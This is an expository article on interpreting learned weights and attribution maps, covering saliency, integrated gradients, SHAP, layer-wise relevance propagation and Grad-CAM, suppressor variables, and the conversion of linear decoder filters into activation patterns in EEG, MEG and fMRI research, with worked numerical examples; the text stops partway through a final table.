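# What learned weights and attribution maps reveal about the signals deep networks use

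## Weights, attribution maps and the questions asked of them

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a patient's record, into a prediction by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic, often billions of them. When a network labels a scan as cancerous, there is no written rule to consult, so researchers try to recover the reason from the numbers. They look at the size of the trained weights, at the attention weights that some models use to average over words or image patches, or at heatmaps that colour each pixel by its importance to the prediction. This field is called explainable AI (XAI) or interpretability.

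These readings can be wrong even for very simple models. For instance, a linear model of brain recordings can give a large weight to a sensor that picks up none of the signal in question. Deep networks have this problem and others.

### Weights, activations and scores

A model's features are its inputs, such as pixels, words or laboratory values. The target is what the model should predict about the world, such as whether the patient is ill. A weight is a number that, once the model is trained, stays the same for every input. An activation is the number that a unit inside the network (a "neuron") produces for one particular input. Neuron *i* passes the product of its activation and the connection's weight, $a_i w_{ij}$, to neuron *j*, so even a huge weight contributes nothing when the activation is zero.

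The chain ends with the prediction score. A classifier computes a raw score $S_c$ for each class *c*, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one. Attribution work usually starts from the raw score. A class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, so Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred raw scores when they generated images typical of a class.

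### From a weight to a heatmap

An attribution map assigns a score to each input feature of one prediction. The idea grew out of linear models, where the output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b$. Simonyan and colleagues thought it easy to see that in such a model the magnitude of a weight defines the importance of its pixel. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, so they used the gradient $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$, which is the rate at which the class score changes as pixel *i* alone changes. Near the given image, the network behaves roughly like a linear model with these gradients as its weights. A saliency map shows their absolute values as an image. A related method, gradient times input, multiplies each gradient by the value of its feature, giving $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. In a linear model, this product is the term $w_ix_i$.

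Both break down where the function has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with one input whose output climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although that one input is responsible for the whole rise. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline $x'$ (a black image, say), moves in a straight line to the actual input and averages the gradient on the way:

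$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(z(t)\big)\,dt, \qquad z(t) = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x$$

Here $z(t)$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change. The attributions always sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. They also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider the function $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each input receives ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first input receives 0 and the second receives 1.

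Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's payoff among its players. In a model, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's expected output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a family of practical approximations to these values. For a linear model with independent features, the value is $w_i(x_i - \mathrm{E}[x_i])$, the weight times the feature's difference from its average. When features are correlated, the result depends on how one fills in the features not yet added. Interventional Shapley values use values drawn without regard to the known features, while observational ones use only values that occur together with them.

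Well-motivated attribution methods can disagree even on simple functions. One example is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Sundararajan and colleagues, who favour integrated gradients, concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

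Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the prediction score and share it out one layer at a time. In the basic rule, neuron *i* receives from neuron *k* the portion

$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}},$$

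that is, a share of *k*'s relevance in proportion to what *i* fed into *k*. The total stays constant from layer to layer. A positive value at a pixel counts as evidence for the class, a negative value as evidence against it.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes attributions at a late layer rather than at the pixels. It applies to image networks whose late layers hold a stack of coarse grids of activations, the feature maps $A^k$ (14 by 14 cells in the networks of the time). The method averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative cells to zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. The result is a smooth blob over a region when enlarged to the size of the picture.

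These formulas contain the model, the input and sometimes the distribution of inputs. The target appears in none of them.

### Dependence and association

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at". Such phrases, like the common question "what does the network use?", conflate two properties of a feature. The first is functional dependence, which means that the model's output changes when the feature changes. The second is statistical association, which means that the feature, taken alone, carries information about the target in the data. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, write this association as $X_j \not\perp Y$, meaning that feature and target are not statistically independent.

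A medical case shows how the two come apart. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that goes with high blood pressure but is equally common at all ages. Blood pressure also rises with age in healthy people, so a good model has to correct for age. Some invented round numbers make the arithmetic visible. Suppose a healthy person's reading is 100 plus half their age, the disease adds 20, and the population consists of these four types of patient in equal numbers:

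| Age | Ill? | Blood pressure | Model output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | no | 120 | 0 |
| 40 | yes | 140 | 20 |
| 80 | no | 140 | 0 |
| 80 | yes | 160 | 20 |

The model "pressure − ½ × age − 100" separates ill patients from healthy ones perfectly. Age alone does not predict illness, since half of the 40-year-olds and half of the 80-year-olds are ill. Yet the weight of −½ on age is necessary, because the two patients with a pressure reading of 140 can't be told apart without it. Statisticians call an input like age a suppressor variable. It has no association with the target but improves the prediction by letting the model cancel irrelevant variation in another input.

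The average reading is 140 and the average age is 60, so for the healthy 80-year-old, the interventional Shapley values are 1 × (140 − 140) = 0 for blood pressure and −½ × (80 − 60) = −10 for age. They attribute the patient's healthy classification entirely to age. This correctly describes the model's arithmetic, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude that old age protects against the disease. Wilming and colleagues warn of the same mistake with a marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, where a clinician might conclude that sex itself is linked to the disease.

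Functional dependence also varies with what else is held fixed. If a clerk changes the recorded age from 40 to 80 and leaves a reading of 140 alone, the output falls from 20 to 0. If a healthy person ages from 40 to 80, the reading rises with age and the output stays at 0. Haufe and colleagues use a similar example to question whether "using a feature" has a clear meaning. For the attribution methods above, the relevant sense of dependence is usually the one in the clerk example, where one number changes and the rest stay fixed.

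Conversely, a feature can be associated with a model's output even though the model does not depend on it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on 25,535 people from a US health survey to predict death within five years. The model received age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The interventional Shapley value for body mass index was exactly zero, but the observational value was not, because body mass index correlates with features the model did receive.

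Chen and colleagues do not think either version is wrong. In a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, which lowered the predicted risk far more when they used the interventional ranking than when they used the observational one. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined a drug response, the observational ranking recovered more of those 40. They conclude that one must choose between being true to the model and being true to the data, and that being true to the model is the right choice for most uses of explainable AI.

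The data version of SHAP still credits suppressors. For the healthy 80-year-old, knowing only the age leaves the expected output at 10. But once the reading of 140 is known, adding the age lowers the expected output from 10 to 0. Averaged over the two orders, age still receives −5. Haufe and colleagues list both forms of SHAP among the methods that credit suppressors, along with gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation.

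They regard this as a failure and propose the statistical association property, which allows a feature non-zero importance only if it is statistically associated with the target. Sundararajan and colleagues instead require that a feature receive non-zero credit whenever an input and its baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. The two middle rows of the table differ only in age, and their outputs are 20 and 0. The second requirement therefore forces a method to credit age, while the first forbids it, so no method can satisfy both on this model. Better algorithms will not settle this disagreement, because it concerns how the reader intends to use the number. A developer deciding which inputs to drop should keep age, while a scientist looking for correlates of the disease should ignore it. An auditor who finds a weight on sex in a hiring model cannot tell from the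 weight alone whether the model exploits sex or subtracts its influence from something else.

### Why a convincing map settles neither question

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing models, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. A heatmap that covers the dog in a picture labelled "dog" is plausible, but it may not be faithful. The paper's own example is a system with an extra component that learns from human-written explanations to justify each decision. Its text may become very persuasive, but nothing guarantees that the text is linked to the computation behind the decision.

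A viewer who judges a heatmap compares it with their own idea of where the evidence lies. This comparison cannot establish functional dependence, because the viewer does not change the input, or association, because the viewer does not examine the data. Sarpong and Commey point out that a map can perfectly match a human-drawn box around the object while the model relies on something outside the box. A strange map is also hard to interpret, since the method may be faulty or the model may behave strangely. Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate these cases, so they turned to axioms. Experts are not reliable judges of association either, because the data may hold real patterns that nobody knows about yet, and an expert would then reject a correct explanation.

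An unexpected attribution map can help reveal bias in the training data. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, which they took as a sign that the network was using gender. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the training set by gender, accuracy on new pictures rose from 82% to 90%. This fits their interpretation, although balancing the data might well have helped whatever the map had shown.

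The same paper measures the two properties separately. For human trust, 54 crowd workers compared explanations from two networks that had made identical predictions, and rated the more accurate network as more reliable. For faithfulness, the paper compares Grad-CAM with occlusion maps, which record how much the score changes when a patch of the image is masked. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with occlusion maps averaged 0.254 for Grad-CAM, which is weak but higher than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older gradient method. Other measures of faithfulness rest on other assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem because conclusions vary across tasks and models. A claim that a map is faithful is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

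### Four kinds of test

In a planted ground truth test, researchers build data or a model whose relevant features they know beforehand, and check whether the map marks them. In a randomisation test, they replace the trained weights with random numbers, or train on shuffled labels, and see whether the map changes. In a removal test, they delete features in order of attributed importance and record how the output or accuracy changes. In an intervention, they alter an input or an internal activation and observe the effect on the output.

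Removal and intervention mainly test functional dependence. Deleting age from the table above cuts the best possible accuracy from 100% to 75%, so a map that credits age would pass a removal test. Haufe and colleagues object to such tests for this reason. Randomisation can expose a map that hardly depends on the trained model, but a map that passes may still mislead. Researchers can use planted ground truth to address either question, depending on what they plant. Wilming and colleagues plant pixels associated with the target. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol for text in which researchers insert a shortcut word, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and then check whether it ranks near the top. A map that highlights a suppressor scores lower on the first kind of benchmark, but could score higher on one built like the second.

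## Linear decoders of brain recordings: filters and activation patterns

Brain researchers encountered the age problem in models far simpler than deep networks. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at electrodes on the scalp, magnetoencephalography (MEG) records magnetic fields just outside the head, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen levels in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Each electrode, sensor or voxel is one channel, and each channel picks up a mixture of many processes. A linear decoder multiplies every channel by a weight and adds the results to estimate something about the person, such as whether they are imagining moving their left or right hand.

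A brain-computer interface, through which a paralysed patient might communicate, only needs accurate estimates from its decoder, but a neuroscientist usually wants to know where in the brain the relevant activity arises. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that the decoder's weights can be misleading about this, because channels without the signal can have large weights and channels with it can have small ones. In their extreme case, a surgeon who plans an operation from a decoder's weights cuts the wrong tissue and misses the right tissue. Stefan Haufe was lead author of both this paper and the 2026 paper with the blood pressure example, which extends the argument to explainable AI in general.

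### Two channels and one signal

Suppose channel 1 records the signal of interest *s* plus a strong distractor *d*, such as the heartbeat, while channel 2 records only the distractor:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The difference $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal exactly, so the best decoder has the weights (1, −1). Channel 2 gets a weight as large in magnitude as channel 1's, although it contains none of the signal. Channel 2 is a suppressor variable, like age. Haufe and colleagues argue that one may conclude from the two non-zero weights only that at least one of the channels contains the signal.

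The example appeared earlier in *Recipes for the linear analysis of EEG* (2005), with the same pair of equations but a second brain process in place of the heartbeat. That paper also describes a case where two neighbouring electrodes both record the signal, each with independent noise. Here the weights (1, 1) are useful because adding the channels strengthens the signal relative to the noise.

A suppressor's weight need not be negative. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health*, a study that predicts people's test scores from the connections between brain regions, gives a hypothetical example in which one connection equals the score minus head motion and another equals head motion. The best weights are (1, 1), although the second connection is unrelated to the score. The same weights can therefore occur whether both channels contain the signal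 or only one does.

A well-trained classifier can give weight to a channel that is uninformative by itself, because doing so can reduce its error. Blankertz, Lemm and colleagues, in *Single-Trial Analysis and Classification of ERP Components*, simulated two electrodes from which a classifier could tell two conditions apart with 15% error. To both electrodes they then added a disturbance from the back of the head, an alpha rhythm unrelated to the task, at 0.4 and 0.2 times its original strength. The error rose to 37%. When they gave the classifier a third electrode at the back of the head, which was uninformative about the conditions by itself, the error fell to 16%. As with age, a map that marks this electrode as important would pass a removal test, because the classifier does worse without it.

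The same thing happens when the channels are moments in time. A classifier that detects the brain's response to a stimulus may subtract the activity just before the stimulus as a baseline, which gives that earlier activity nonzero weights. Someone who took the weights to show when the brain carries information about the stimulus would wrongly conclude that it responds before the stimulus occurs.

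### Backward and forward models

A decoder is a backward model, because it computes the signal from the data. For *M* channels and *K* signals, it has the form

$$\hat{s} = W^\top x,$$

where the hat marks an estimate. Each column of *W* is an extraction filter, which holds the weights for one signal. A forward model goes the other way and describes the data as the result of the signals plus noise:

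$$x = A s + \varepsilon$$

Each column of *A* is an activation pattern, which gives the strength and sign of one signal in each channel. The noise $\varepsilon$ covers everything else, including brain activity that the researcher isn't studying. Machine learning researchers usually call forward models generative and supervised backward models discriminative.

For EEG, the linear forward model describes the physics well, because currents in the brain spread through the tissue and skull, and their contributions add up at each electrode. For fMRI, using the model means assuming that each voxel's reading is a sum over several processes.

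In the heartbeat example, the signal has the pattern (1, 0) and the distractor has the pattern (1, 1). A filter must respond to the signal and cancel the distractor. Its product with (1, 1) must therefore be zero, which forces the two weights to be equal and opposite. Blankertz and colleagues give the general condition that recovering a source with pattern $a_1$ from a mixture with another source with pattern $a_2$ requires $w^\top a_2 = 0$ and $w^\top a_1 > 0$. The filter for one source depends on where the other source shows up. A real recording contains many such sources, and each weight is a compromise between amplifying the signal and cancelling the others.

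Filters therefore change with the noise even when the signal stays the same. Haufe and colleagues report that recordings from the same person doing the same task in the same session often give considerably different filters, while the patterns remain relatively stable.

### Turning a filter into a pattern

Researchers who have trained a decoder know *W* and want *A*. The theorem in Haufe and colleagues assumes that all variables have mean zero and that no estimated signal is a linear combination of the others. It considers forward models of the form $x = A\hat{s} + \varepsilon$, in which the noise is uncorrelated with the decoder's outputs. Exactly one such model exists for any linear decoder, and its patterns are

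$$A = \Sigma_x\, W\, \Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the channels and $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ is the covariance matrix of the outputs.

The proof substitutes each model into the other:

1. Putting the forward model into the decoder gives $\hat{s} = W^\top A\hat{s} + W^\top\varepsilon$. Multiply this by $\hat{s}^\top$ and average over all samples. The noise term vanishes because noise and outputs are uncorrelated, which leaves $\Sigma_{\hat{s}} = W^\top A\,\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$. Since $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ has an inverse, $W^\top A$ must be the identity matrix *I*.
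2. Putting the decoder into the forward model gives $\varepsilon = (I - AW^\top)x$. Multiplying by $W^\top$ and using step 1, one finds $W^\top\varepsilon = (W^\top - W^\top)x = 0$. The decoder is blind to whatever this model treats as noise.
3. Because noise and outputs are uncorrelated, the covariance of the data splits into two parts, $\Sigma_x = A\Sigma_{\hat{s}}A^\top + \Sigma_\varepsilon$. Multiply both sides from the right by $W\Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}$. The first part becomes *A* by step 1, and the second becomes zero by step 2.

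Such a model always exists. If *A* is defined by the formula and $\varepsilon = x - A\hat{s}$, then the covariance of $\varepsilon$ with the outputs is $\mathrm{E}[x\hat{s}^\top] - \Sigma_xW$. This is zero because $\hat{s} = W^\top x$ makes the two terms equal.

With a single signal, *W* is one column *w* and the formula becomes

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat{s})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})}.$$

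The pattern is proportional to the covariance between each channel and the decoder's output when the decoder is run on the data. In the heartbeat example, the output is *s*. Channel 1 contains *s* with strength 1, and channel 2 is uncorrelated with *s* if the heartbeat is independent of the signal, so the pattern is (1, 0).

The formula also gives different patterns for the two cases with the weights (1, 1). For the neighbouring electrodes, both channels covary equally with the output if their noise is equally strong, and the pattern is (½, ½). For the connections with head motion, the pattern is (1, 0), provided that motion is unrelated to the score. The patterns differ only because $\Sigma_x$ differs, so no operation on the weights alone could distinguish the two cases. The pseudoinverse, a standard way to invert a non-square matrix, uses only the weights. It turns (1, −1) into (½, −½),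 so the heartbeat channel still looks like a source of the signal.

Parra, Alvino and colleagues had already derived the one-signal version in *Linear Spatial Integration for Single-Trial Detection in Encephalography* (2002), as a least-squares regression of the sensor readings on the decoder's output. They called the result a "sensor projection". They used 122 MEG sensors to predict whether a person was about to press a button with the left or right hand. For the subject they illustrate, a single current source fitted the projection with an accuracy of 64% and lay in the sensorimotor cortex's area for the left hand. Haufe and colleagues show that the regression and their theorem give the same answer for any number of signals.

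### The Gaussian example

The heartbeat example has no noise besides the distractor. A more realistic one in the same paper has two experimental conditions and two channels whose readings follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in each condition. The means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only channel 1 differs between the conditions. Around these means, the readings scatter with the same covariance matrix in both:

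$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

For such data, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is the best possible classifier. Its weights are the inverse of the covariance matrix times the difference between the means, which is (3, 0). The determinant of the matrix is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, so

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-) = \frac{1}{0.063}\begin{pmatrix} 0.15 & 0.30 \\ 0.30 & 1.02 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.063}\begin{pmatrix} 0.45 \\ 0.90 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

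Channel 2 has the same distribution in both conditions, but it receives twice the weight of channel 1 because the noise in the two channels has negative covariance. When the noise in channel 2 is one unit too high, the noise in channel 1 is on average 0.30/0.15 = 2 units too low, and adding twice channel 2 offsets this. The noise variance falls from 1.02 for channel 1 alone to 0.42 for the weighted sum, while the distance between the conditions stays at 3. The correlation with the condition rises from 0.83 to 0.92. If both conditions are equally common, the error rate falls from about 7% to 1%.

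To get the pattern, one needs the covariance of all the data, which includes the difference between the conditions. With equally many recordings of each, this adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of channel 1:

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 3.27 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.67 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The variance of the output $x_1 + 2x_2$ is also 2.67, so the pattern is (1, 0), which is correct.

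Haufe and colleagues chose the covariance matrix so that these weights would come out, and they point out that other choices can produce worse mismatches. One can see this by keeping their noise and changing where the signal appears:

| Difference between the means | Direction of the LDA weights |
|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (1, 2) |
| (3, −0.6) | (1, 1.07) |
| (3.4, −1) | (1, 0) |

In the second row, channel 2 has a positive weight even though it is lower in the condition where channel 1 is higher. In the third row, channel 2 has a weight of zero even though it differs between the conditions. The size and sign of a channel's weight therefore don't reliably indicate its signal, even when the weight is zero.

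The pattern in each row is proportional to the difference in means on the left because LDA multiplies that difference by the inverse of the covariance, and the conversion to a pattern multiplies by the covariance again. The same happens with ordinary least-squares regression. Its weights are $\Sigma_x^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)$ for a target *y*, so the pattern is proportional to $\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)$, the covariance of each channel with the target. A researcher could compute this one channel at a time without training a decoder. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that such a decoder improves the estimate of the target but adds nothing to the map. The conversion is more useful for decoders with other training objectives, for which the proportionality is only approximate, and for methods that extract signals without labels.

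### Simulated and real recordings

The theorem guarantees a forward model for the decoder's output, but whether that model describes the true signal depends on how well the decoder isolates the signal from limited data. Haufe and colleagues tested this on simulated recordings with a known signal, using 64 channels in an 8-by-8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, with opposite signs, and a distractor appeared in the upper left and upper right. The recordings were 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% other noise. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements each, with a new random noise covariance for each dataset.

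On each dataset they trained logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, in three versions. One had no regularisation, which is a penalty on the weights that discourages overly complex models. Another had an L1 penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero, and the third had an L2 penalty on the sum of their squares, which shrinks them all. The score was the correlation between each map and the signal's true pattern:

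| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the class | 0.87 |
| Patterns computed from any of the three decoders | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Covariance of each channel with the class | within the same range |

All the filters had large weights in the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor. These weights were highly stable across datasets and would have been statistically significant. A significance test can show that the best decoder gives a location nonzero weight, but that location may contain no signal.

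Correlation did worse than covariance because it divides by each channel's total variability. The strong distractor increased that variability in the upper left corner, so the signal looked weaker there, although it was as strong as in the lower left.

The simulation favored the patterns, since the data followed a linear forward model and 1,000 measurements are plenty for 64 channels. More data would not have fixed the filters, because even a perfectly estimated filter would need weights in the upper right to cancel the distractor. The patterns also tied with the plain covariance, which supports the point about least squares, since here too the map did not require the decoder.

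One test compared filters and activation patterns on real EEG, which had no labels. A person sat in the driver's seat of a parked car for five minutes with eyes closed while 59 electrodes recorded. The researchers used a method that searches for combinations of channels with a strong alpha rhythm, at 8 to 13 cycles per second, and examined the five best. For each combination's filter and pattern, they looked for the single point-like current source, or dipole, whose predicted scalp voltages best matched the map. The correlation was 0.96 to 0.98 for the patterns and only 0.27 to 0.56 for the filters.

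The sources fitted to the patterns lay in central and occipital areas, where earlier research places the resting rhythms of the motor and visual systems. The sources fitted to the filters all lay at the surface of the brain, and would have been in the skull or skin if the search had included those tissues. All five filters had their largest weights at central electrodes, although three of the rhythms came from the back of the head.

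Nobody knows the true sources in this recording, so the dipole fits are weaker evidence than the simulation. They show that each pattern resembles what a single source in a head could produce. A filter has no such physical constraint. Haufe and colleagues call fitting a dipole to a filter conceptually wrong, and did it only to demonstrate what happens.

The mismatch is sometimes smaller. The same paper analyses simultaneous fMRI and electrode recordings from the visual cortex of an anaesthetised macaque, using a method that finds the two filters whose outputs correlate best. Both the filters and the patterns peaked close to the electrode and at a delay of about five seconds between neural activity and blood response. The filters were noisier, and the patterns also showed a dip at about 15 seconds, which fits the known course of the blood response.

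### Why penalties on the weights do not solve the problem

Regularised weights scored higher in the simulation, but Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *Parameter interpretation, regularization and source localization in multivariate linear models*, reject the inference that a well-chosen penalty makes weights readable. The inference is especially appealing for sparse weights, because a map with a few bright spots looks like a finding about a few brain regions.

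A penalty acts on *w*, but the location of the signal depends on $\Sigma_x w$, and either vector can be sparse when the other is not. In the Gaussian example, the weights (1, 2) use both channels to extract a signal that is in only one. In the last row of the table of means, the weights (1, 0) use only the first channel, although the signal is in both.

Penalties do bring the weights closer to the pattern in some cases, and the reason is instructive. The L2 penalty in least-squares regression (ridge regression) changes the weights to

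$$w = (\Sigma_x + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

where λ is the strength of the penalty. When λ is very large, the covariance matrix hardly matters and the weights become proportional to the difference in means. For the Gaussian example, the formulas give these values:

| λ | Weights | Pattern computed from them | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 1.0% |
| 0.15 | (1, 1) | (1, −0.05) | 2.3% |
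| 1.35 | (1, 0.2) | (1, −0.08) | 5.8% |
| very large | (1, 0) | (1, −0.09) | 6.9% |

At the bottom of the table, the weights match the signal because the classifier no longer cancels any noise. It now just compares means channel by channel, and its errors have increased sevenfold. The computed pattern has become slightly wrong because the classifier's output is now just channel 1, including its noise, which is correlated with channel 2. A pattern describes where the decoder's output appears in the data, so its accuracy depends on the quality of the decoder.

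Researchers normally choose the penalty strength that gives the best predictions on held-out data. The resulting weights lie somewhere between the two extremes, and no one can tell from the weights how close they are to either one.

Blankertz and colleagues observed this transition in real EEG from people using a typewriter controlled by attending to symbols on a screen. They used shrinkage, which replaces the estimated covariance matrix with a blend of itself and a multiple of the identity matrix. Without shrinkage, the filter was an intricate map with substantial weights at the back of the head, a region that did not contribute to the brain response they were classifying. As they increased shrinkage, the filter gradually became the smooth difference between the two average responses.

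Regularisation is still useful for prediction. In the same typewriter data, with 385 features and only 750 training examples, shrinkage cut the error of LDA from 25% to 4%. Unregularised LDA has to estimate more than 70,000 covariance entries from those examples, and errors in the estimates make the filter less accurate. A decoder that estimates the signal better also yields a better pattern, so Haufe and colleagues recommend regularising for accuracy and then converting the filter to a pattern. A researcher who believes that few regions are active can instead penalise the pattern directly, in the regression of the data on the decoder's output. In Haufe and colleagues' simulation this made no significant difference, though it helped somewhat when there were fewer measurements.

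### When filter and pattern coincide

The one-signal formula shows when the weights can be used in place of the pattern. Haufe and colleagues require the channels to be uncorrelated. Each entry of the pattern is then proportional to the channel's variance times its weight, $a_i \propto \mathrm{Var}(x_i)\,w_i$, so the weights and the pattern have the same zeros and signs, but their relative sizes may differ. For example, if two uncorrelated channels have variances of 1 and 100, the weights (1, 1) correspond to the pattern (1, 100).

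*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies the distinction to activations inside AI models. It states the stricter requirement that the covariance be isotropic, meaning that all channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Rescaling every channel to the same variance beforehand makes the two conditions equivalent.

A single filter *w* is proportional to its pattern whenever $\Sigma_x w$ is a multiple of *w*, which can happen even if the channels are correlated. Blankertz and colleagues give an example with two sources, no further noise, and patterns at right angles. The wanted source's pattern can serve as the filter there because it removes the other source. In the heartbeat example, the patterns (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, so the filter has to point in a different direction from the signal's pattern to remove the distractor.

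These conditions almost never hold in brain recordings. Neighbouring electrodes pick up the same currents, and Haufe and colleagues also found overlapping patterns in fMRI.

### Decoder maps in current research

Many neuroscientists now routinely convert their decoders' weights into activation patterns. *Decoding the Direction of Bistable Illusory Motion from Source-Reconstructed MEG Signals* divides each feature's covariance with the decoder's score by the score's variance, as in the one-signal formula. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses the implementation in MNE-Python, a software package for EEG and MEG, and keeps only the absolute values because the signs can depend on arbitrary choices, such as which class counts as positive.

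Other papers still interpret the weights directly. *Versatile Framework with Semantic and Structural guidance for Image Reconstruction* (2026) reconstructs pictures from viewers' fMRI recordings and treats the linear decoder's weight at each voxel as that voxel's importance. The weights were largest in higher visual areas for a picture's meaning and in early visual areas for its structure. *Robust Sparse Bayesian Learning Based on Minimum Error Entropy* (2025) likewise treats the match between its sparse decoders' weights and the known layout of the visual cortex as a point in the decoders' favour.

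If a map matches known anatomy, that is some evidence that it tracks the signal, since a filter dominated by noise cancellation would be unlikely to match by chance. But this check works only where the anatomy is already known. A large weight in an unexpected place could reflect a previously unknown source of the signal or a suppressor, and the channel's covariance with the decoder's output would help to tell which.

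The conversion becomes harder when a model has more than one stage. Some small neural networks for MEG have several branches, each of which learns a spatial filter over the sensors and a temporal filter. According to *Interpretable MEG Decoding of Perceived Speech* (2026), earlier attempts to interpret these networks did not account for the fact that training adjusts both filters together. For example, if the temporal filter removes a fast disturbance, the spatial filter does not have to cancel it. The remedy is to compute the sensor covariance from data that have passed through the same branch's temporal filter.

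No such formula exists for nonlinear models in general. Haufe and colleagues suggest regressing the data on the model's output, or using the feature importance ranking measure (FIRM), which comes from bioinformatics. FIRM averages the model's output over all cases that share a given value of a feature, then measures how much this average varies across values. For a linear decoder with one output and channels of equal variance, it agrees with the activation pattern. In the blood pressure table, the model's average output is 10 for both the 40-year-olds and the 80-year-olds, so FIRM assigns age an importance of zero. It assigns blood pressure a nonzero importance, because the average rises from 0 at a reading of 120 to 10 at 140 and 20 at 160.

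## When an activation pattern can be trusted

Even a useless decoder has an activation pattern that correctly describes how the decoder's output shows up in each channel. But most people want to know where the true signal appears, and inferring this from the pattern requires further assumptions about the data and the decoder.

### What a pattern picks up besides the signal

Suppose the data follow the forward model $x = as + \varepsilon$, where *s* is the true signal and *a* its true pattern. A real decoder makes some error *r*, so its output is $\hat{s} = s + r$. The computed pattern is proportional to the covariance between the data and this output, which has three parts:

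$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat{s}) = a\,\mathrm{Var}(s) + \mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon, s) + \mathrm{Cov}(x, r)$$

The pattern is correct if only $a\,\mathrm{Var}(s)$ remains. The term $\mathrm{Cov}(x, r)$ comes from an inaccurate decoder. Take the heartbeat example again ($x_1 = s + d$, $x_2 = d$), let the heartbeat have four times the variance of the signal, and let the decoder subtract too little of channel 2:

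| Weights | Correlation of output with signal | Pattern, scaled to 1 in channel 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1.00 | (1, 0) |
| (1, −0.9) | 0.98 | (1, 0.29) |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.71 | (1, 0.67) |
| (1, 0) | 0.45 | (1, 0.80) |

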